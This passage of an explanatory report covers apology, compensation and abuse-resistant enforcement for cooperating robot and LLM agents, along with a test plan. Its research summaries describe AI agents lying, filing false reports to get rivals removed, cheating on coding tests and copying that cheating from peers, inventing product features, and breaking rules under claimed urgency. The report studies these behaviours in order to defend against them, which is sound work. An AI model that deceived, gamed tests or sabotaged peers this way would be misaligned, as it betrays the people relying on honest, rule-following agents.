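Another 480 games used penalty points instead of rewards. An agent that defected alone got 0 points and its partner got 10. An agent that apologised could also take on some of its partner's points. The table covers the 30 games per model in which the first agent had defected alone, and the first agent apologised in all of them.

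| Model | Apologies with a payment | Average payment | Both cooperated next, after a payment | Both cooperated next, without a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | Only one game |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | No games |

Gemini's results are the most encouraging for compensation. It cooperated in all 30 games, but its victims cooperated almost only when they had been paid. Claude's results count against compensation. Mistral was the most willing to pay, and the only model that also paid when both agents had defected, but its victims cooperated in only one of 30 games.

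These payments look large enough by the theory's standard. In two of the three versions of the game, a lone defector saved 2 penalty points compared with mutual cooperation, and every model's average payment was larger than that. In the third version, the defector saved 5. But the game ended after the next move, and the payments didn't count towards any later score. In O'Connor's account, a costly apology is worthwhile because it lets the defector return to a long period of cooperation. The agents' prompt described a repeated game, but there was no such period to return to.

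Some agents also seem to have confused the two moves. The prompts called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B". In one game, Claude proposed that both agents choose Option A to avoid losses, and gave up 2 points as a gesture of trust. Both agents then defected. When Mistral was the victim, it consistently encouraged both agents to choose Option A in its explanations, although it mentioned future cooperation in its apologies. Ufeoshi and colleagues can't tell whether this was a misunderstanding, a mismatch between writing and choosing, or an attempt to influence the partner. A repair message should therefore name the act itself, such as driving with the arrows, and avoid words like "cooperate".

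### Why these are only associations

The figures don't show that apologising made anyone more cooperative, because the agents chose for themselves whether to apologise. Claude's gap between 0.73 and 0.41 may instead come from the history described in the prompt. After defecting alone, Claude apologised in about 70% of games if the prompt described an earlier round in which both agents had apologised, but in only 23% if Claude alone had apologised. A history of mutual apologies could also have made both agents more willing to cooperate, since the partner faced the same history. They would then have cooperated more often in games with an apology even if the apology itself had no effect.

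The same problem affects the payments, since Gemini may have paid when its partner would have cooperated anyway. Ufeoshi and colleagues acknowledge that, to find out, researchers would have to decide at random which agents apologise and how much they pay.

Each model also played only against copies of itself. GPT-5.5's payments may have worked because another GPT-5.5 interprets a payment the same way, and the games don't show how Mistral would respond to one. The operator of a warehouse with robots from several suppliers would need to test mixed pairs. They would also need to test justifications, because the apologies in the experiment came from agents that had no good reason to defect. An agent like A does have a good reason, so it wouldn't have to apologise.

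### What A should send

A's final message should let B and the fleet manager close the case without having to ask anything. It needs five parts:

1. The end of the exception: aisle 7 is clear, and the arrows apply again.
2. An account of the deviation: A drove against the arrows for 52 seconds because its battery had reached 71 °C and was still heating up. The signed readings are attached.
3. Any fault: A doesn't apologise for turning round. It had announced about 40 seconds, so it apologises for the poor estimate.
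4. Compensation: B gets 3 points for the delay, and the payment doesn't admit fault.
5. What to expect: A will turn round again if another battery leaks, and will allow more time in its estimate.

If A couldn't send a warning, it should send the account as soon as it can, before it next meets B, and explain why it was silent. If A's radio is still broken, the fleet manager can pass on the message from A's log. A could tell the people in the aisle, "The aisle is clear. I turned round to get a hot battery away from you. Sorry for holding you up."

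Who pays B should depend on what the log shows. If the readings confirm the leak and the operator had maintained the battery properly, a shared fund could pay, so that the cost doesn't discourage honest deviations. If the operator had skipped the check, the operator should pay, as the ferryman who overloaded his barge would have had to. A robot that invented the leak should pay B itself, on top of any fine. The payment has to exceed the 2 points the robot gained, or it could use the aisle in the wrong direction, apologize, and lose nothing.

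B should reply that it accepts A's account, or say what it disputes, so that A knows whether to expect retaliation. The manager then records the waiver and tells the other robots. But even a complete message will probably restore less trust each time. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites evidence that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as violations accumulate. If A has a third leaking battery in a month, its operator would do more to restore B's trust by replacing the batteries than A would by explaining again.

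## Testing the arrangement against abuse

To test whether the signals work, an evaluator has to stage both emergencies and lies, so that they know whether each claim is true before a robot makes it. Rare fines and feuds in the warehouse aren't enough evidence, because they would be rare if every claim were true, but also if every lie succeeded.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | When it misleads |
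|---|---|---|
| Justified exceptions wrongly sanctioned | Share of all justified exceptions that end in a sanction | Looks perfect if observers excuse everyone |
| False claims wrongly excused | Share of all false claims that end in a waiver | Looks perfect if observers excuse no one |
| Rounds until cooperation resumes | Rounds from the deviation until the two robots cooperate as often as they did before it | Looks short if the robots rarely cooperated before |
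| Pretender's gain | Pretender's score minus its score if it had kept to the arrows | An average can hide one kind of lie that pays |
| Drift in ordinary compliance | Change in wrong-way driving when there is no emergency | Looks like zero if the test is too short |

The third measure requires a fair baseline for normal cooperation. Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, followed groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents from a disruption, through their worst point, to the end of the episode. They compared every group with the same baseline because the groups behaved differently even without a disruption. If each fleet were compared only with its own normal behavior, one whose robots never trusted each other would seem to recover at once.

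Tests should measure how often agents lie separately from how much harm the lies cause. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports that giving agents a memory of other agents' reputations reduced backstabbing but left the overall rate of lying unchanged.

Drift is the easiest measure to forget, but there is now strong evidence that it matters. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave coding agents a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When the shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Results varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

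This is a problem for waivers, because a log entry that excuses A also records that the fleet accepted wrong-way driving. The comparison isn't exact, since every coding agent faced the same faulty test, whereas most robots have no leaking battery. A note in the record that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% in one model, but only from 95% to 81% in another. So a waiver that includes the reason may lead to less copying than a bare "no penalty", but the evaluator should test both wordings.

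The design of *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) suits this test. Coding agents working in groups cheated in 66.2% of cases when a scripted teammate told them it had cheated, 55.7% when it told them it had reported the problem honestly, and 62.9% when it said nothing. This effect is much smaller than Vaid's. But among the agents that cheated, those with a cheating teammate were four times as likely to call cheating normal (13.7% against 3.4%), often describing it as the team's norm. A warehouse version would show robots a waived exception, a punished defection, or a robot that keeps to the arrows. The evaluator would then search their logs for phrases like "standard practice", and could also ask each robot how many others it expects to follow the arrows, since *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues for measuring expectations as well as behaviour.

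### What to compare

The evaluator should run every scenario with no signal, with a free signal and with a backed signal. Comparing the first two shows the value of the information, and comparing the last two shows what the backing adds. The ten-round game and the fee-and-audit scheme already predict that a single false claim against a tit-for-tat observer earns −4 points with no signal, +2 with a free signal and −0.2 with a backed one. Honest robots lose the least with the free signal, so it will look like the best of the three if the evaluator tests only honest robots.

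The three versions should have the same emergencies, routes and lost messages. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) similarly replays the same social media conversation with and without moderation. One pair of runs is not enough, though. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found large differences between runs of a simulated town under identical rules.

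A fourth version could replace A's warning with a meaningless tone at the same moment, to check that B responds to the warning's content and not to the interruption. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included a similar control in its test of a reminder meant to make AI merchants more honest. A generic note sent at the same times as the reminder had practically no effect.

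### Ye and Steinhardt's false accusers

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, provide the best model for the whole exercise, because they tested what happens when agents turn an enforcement system against each other. They built three environments for language-model agents:

- In social media marketing, 16 to 64 agents advertise products, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like.
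- In chatbot competition, two agents answer the same request, and five simulated users pick the better answer.
- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents catch fish from one lake, and the stock collapses if they take too many.

Each environment had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive advertising. Agents could report each other for breaking them, and an agent that the system removed earned nothing more. Half of the agents were "good" and half "bad". Ye and Steinhardt produced some of the bad agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They produced others with prompts, ranging from an order to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to get rivals removed with false reports.

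At first, any report removed the agent it named. The agents trained on bad advice soon exploited this in the marketing and chatbot environments, although nobody had taught them to. One wrote that it would report a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Reports removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same agents reported mostly real violations, probably because removing an overfisher leaves more fish for everyone else. But agents ordered to win at all costs filed so many false reports there that the fishery collapsed within three rounds.

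### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms. Naive is the original rule. Checked has a small language model read the target's recent actions and removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. Under Checked, a false reporter loses nothing and can try again in the next round. Backfire also removes any reporter whose report fails the check, which deters liars but punishes honest mistakes just as severely.

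RepVote gives each agent a reliability score based on its history. If checks have confirmed v of its reports and rejected f, its score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A newcomer therefore starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the target, and the system checks the target once the total reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check, but a known liar has to report repeatedly or have others report the same target. After the check, the scores of everyone who reported the target go up or down.

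An agent can cheat RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones. EscRepVote makes this harder by counting the first false report as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on. The formula becomes (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f)). The table below starts with a newcomer.

| False reports | RepVote score | True reports needed to get back to 2/3 | EscRepVote score | True reports needed to get back to 2/3 |
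|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

An agent that files 300 reports and never lets its score drop below 2/3 can include 100 false ones under RepVote, but only nine under EscRepVote.

Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms using two rates. The true removal rate is the share of violators (agents with at least one violation) that the system removes, and the false removal rate is the share of fully compliant agents that it removes. The researchers plotted one rate against the other over 15 rounds and divided the area under the curve by the area that random removals would give. A result of 1 is no better than chance. If the curve were a straight line, a result of 2 would mean that the system was twice as likely to remove a violator as a compliant agent.

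| Mechanism | Marketing, trained bad agents | Chatbots, trained bad agents | Fishery, trained bad agents | Chatbots, agents told to file false reports | Worst of all 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 | 1.77 |

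At its best, the strongest mechanism removed as many violators as Naive with half the false removal rate. Ye and Steinhardt recommend EscRepVote because it came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Backfire has a higher average (3.03 against 2.76) because it works very well when bad agents lie constantly, but it did worse than chance against the trained agents in the chatbot environment. In marketing, when bad agents had orders to win at all costs, the two mechanisms had the same final true removal rate, but Backfire's false removal rate was about twice as high. An operator who doesn't know what kind of liar to expect should care more about the last column than the average.

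### From false accusations to false excuses

Several lessons carry over even though these agents lied about others and a pretender lies about itself. Agents may abuse a signal without being trained or told to, a history reveals more than a single claim, and a test against one kind of liar provides little evidence about another. The reliability score needs more care.

Little is lost when the system ignores an unreliable accuser, because other agents can report the same violation. But A's warning about the battery might be the only one the fleet receives, so a low score should lead to a stricter check and never to automatic disbelief. Escalation is also harsher on claims than on reports. Ye and Steinhardt's agents could file reports in every round, but a robot with an emergency in one round out of ten would need about 180 rounds to make up for two rejected claims. Two faulty readings would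 be enough to put an honest robot in that position, so the fleet shouldn't count errors that a robot itself reports and corrects.

An agent can also erase its history by taking a new name. Under EscRepVote, newcomers start with a score of 2/3, twice that of an agent with one false report. Ye and Steinhardt's agents could not return after removal, so they had no chance to do this. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested fake identities in a market where agents pay for services, and found that manipulating ratings cost attackers 20% of what the targeted buyers spent. An evaluator could similarly measure how much a pretender has to spend to regain other robots' trust.

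The largest difference is what counted as the right answer. The model that labelled violations saw the norms and the agent's conduct, and was told not to assume anything about the broader context, so it would have labelled A a violator and counted A's removal as a success. To test claims of exception, the evaluator has to decide in advance which batteries are really leaking.

Yang and colleagues tested something closer to false excuses, because their agents made claims about themselves. AI merchants wrote product listings and invented features to win sales, and the platform saw only customer complaints, some of them mistaken. A flat penalty for complaints cost honest sellers 9% of their sales, and a reliability score broadly like RepVote's cost them 4%. Honest sellers lost nothing when the penalty began only once complaints exceeded the normal level of mistaken ones. A fleet could likewise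 ignore occasional rejected claims if they are no more frequent than its known rate of sensor failure.

However, the penalty hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They invented fewer features only when they received a short note after each fall in their rating, with an instruction to reconsider what they had just done. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had a similar result in their simulated town, where one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and the typical offender committed its next crime within an hour of game time. This may be an extreme case, because they designed the preventive system they compared with sanctions, and a prompt had made the main offender aggressive. Still, a penalty that makes lying unprofitable in theory may not stop an agent that doesn't connect the penalty with the lie.

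### A test plan for the warehouse

The evaluator can start in simulation and repeat the dangerous parts with real robots and dummy batteries. A setting in each load, known to the evaluator but not to the observers, determines whether its battery counts as leaking.

| Test | What the evaluator varies | Main measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest robots | Real leaks, faulty sensors, a person in the aisle | Justified exceptions wrongly sanctioned | Robots do better by staying silent |
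| Pretenders | Cool batteries and late orders | False claims wrongly excused, pretender's gain | Any kind of lie pays |
| Robots that ignore signals | Their share of the fleet | Rounds until cooperation resumes | A drives at a robot that hasn't acknowledged |
| Lost messages | Warning, acknowledgement or end marker | Rounds until cooperation resumes | A feud or an exception that never ends |
| Ordinary days | Waivers that robots have seen | Drift in ordinary compliance | Wrong-way driving rises without leaks |

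The tests should include four kinds of pretenders. The first should have only a motive to deceive, such as a late order and a bonus for speed. *EAIR* (2026) uses this approach in an office simulation where no prompt hints at deception, so any exaggeration comes from the incentives. The second kind should be told to win at all costs, the third should be given a full description of the audits, and the fourth should get a new name after each lie.

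Some of the lies should claim only urgency. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve language models a weakly enforced purchasing rule. When an employee cited a deadline, compliance fell to 9% or less in every model. Blunt claims of authority reduced compliance less. The models were deciding whether to break a rule themselves, not whether to excuse another agent, but an observer built on a similar model may be just as easily swayed by urgency.

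The evaluator has to score each statement in a claim separately, so that a true statement doesn't excuse an invented one. A pretender might truthfully report a battery at 71 °C and falsely add that the permitted route is blocked. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses the same rule for customer-service agents.

Some robots ignore signals because they are visitors that don't know the code, while others understand it but retaliate anyway. Under the fee-and-audit scheme, an honest robot loses 1.12 points by signalling and saves 6 if the observer responds. Signalling therefore benefits it on average until about 81% of observers ignore the signal, but A must not move towards any observer until it has seen that observer stop.

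Suppose A's broadcast and the manager's relay each fail to reach B 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, B misses both messages in 1% of emergencies. If both messages depend on the same radio network, B could miss both in 10% of emergencies, so the evaluator should test switching off the whole network as well as dropping single messages. The later explanation should then end the feud, and the evaluator should record how long that takes.

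### How many trials are enough

Suppose the operator wants to show that observers excuse fewer than 5% of false claims. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that they would reject n false claims in a row is 0.95ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this has to be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so n = 59.

Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*, approximates the number of trials needed by dividing 3 by the failure rate. That gives 60 trials for a rate of 5% and 300 for a rate of 1%, where the exact number is 299. Okamoto and colleagues ran 25 trials per condition. Even with no failures, that would rule out only rates above about 11%.

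A test that allows no failures often rejects a good arrangement. The operator can allow one or two failures and run more trials, but has to set both numbers before starting.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 87% |

B's heat camera would almost certainly fail the test, because it shows a hot battery for 5% of false claims, the rate the test is meant to exclude. The fleet would also need the signed sensor reading.

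The evaluator needs 59 trials for each kind of pretender, or 236 for the four kinds above. The trials also have to be independent. Fifty-nine lies to the same observer in one run may all fail for the same reason, so the evaluator should take one lie from each of 59 runs and vary the route and observer between runs.

This standard suits a fleet that checks every claim. A fleet that audits only one claim in five excuses at least 80% of lies by design, so it should measure how much pretenders gain on average. Under the fee-and-audit scheme, a pretender gains 1 point from a lie that isn't audited and loses 5 from one that is, for an average of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 2.4. A test with about 390 lies would have only an even chance of showing that the average is below zero. Raising the fine would be easier than proving such a small average loss.

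### Symptoms of common faults

Some faults will appear only after the launch, when robots and their operators have had time to learn.

| Symptom | Likely fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Claims rise, but confirmed leaks don't | Lying pays, or robots are copying an accepted exception | Confirmed share of claims for each robot and operator |
| Silent deviations rise | The fee is too high, or radios are failing | Whether the silent robots logged a good reason |
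| A signal has no end | The end marker was lost, or the robot is using one emergency for several trips | Where the robot and its load are |
| Observers stop reacting | Too many false or irrelevant warnings | Braking times in staged emergencies |
| Nearly every claim passes | The checker has stopped checking | Its response to planted false claims |
| Robots obstruct those that expose lies | Retaliation | Encounters between the two after each rejected claim |

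Claims may rise by chance. If each of 100 rounds has a 10% chance of an emergency, about one honest robot in 50 will make 17 or more claims instead of the expected 10. In a large fleet, some honest robot will nearly always look suspicious, so the manager should compare claims with confirmed leaks before accusing a robot.

A signal that never ends lets the robot keep breaking the norm after its reason no longer applies, and it keeps others waiting after the danger has passed. Every signal should expire unless the robot renews it. When it expires, observers should treat the exception as over but still check that the aisle is clear, because the robot may have broken down in it.

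The most dangerous fault is that observers stop reacting to warnings, and this may not show in the log. B can keep acknowledging every warning automatically while braking later each time. The evaluator will notice this only by measuring what B does in unannounced drills that use a real warning and a dummy battery.

Offenders may retaliate against the agents that report them, as they did in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town. B's camera record could expose A's lie, so B may need protection from A's operator. For example, the manager could publish the verdict without naming the robot that supplied the evidence.
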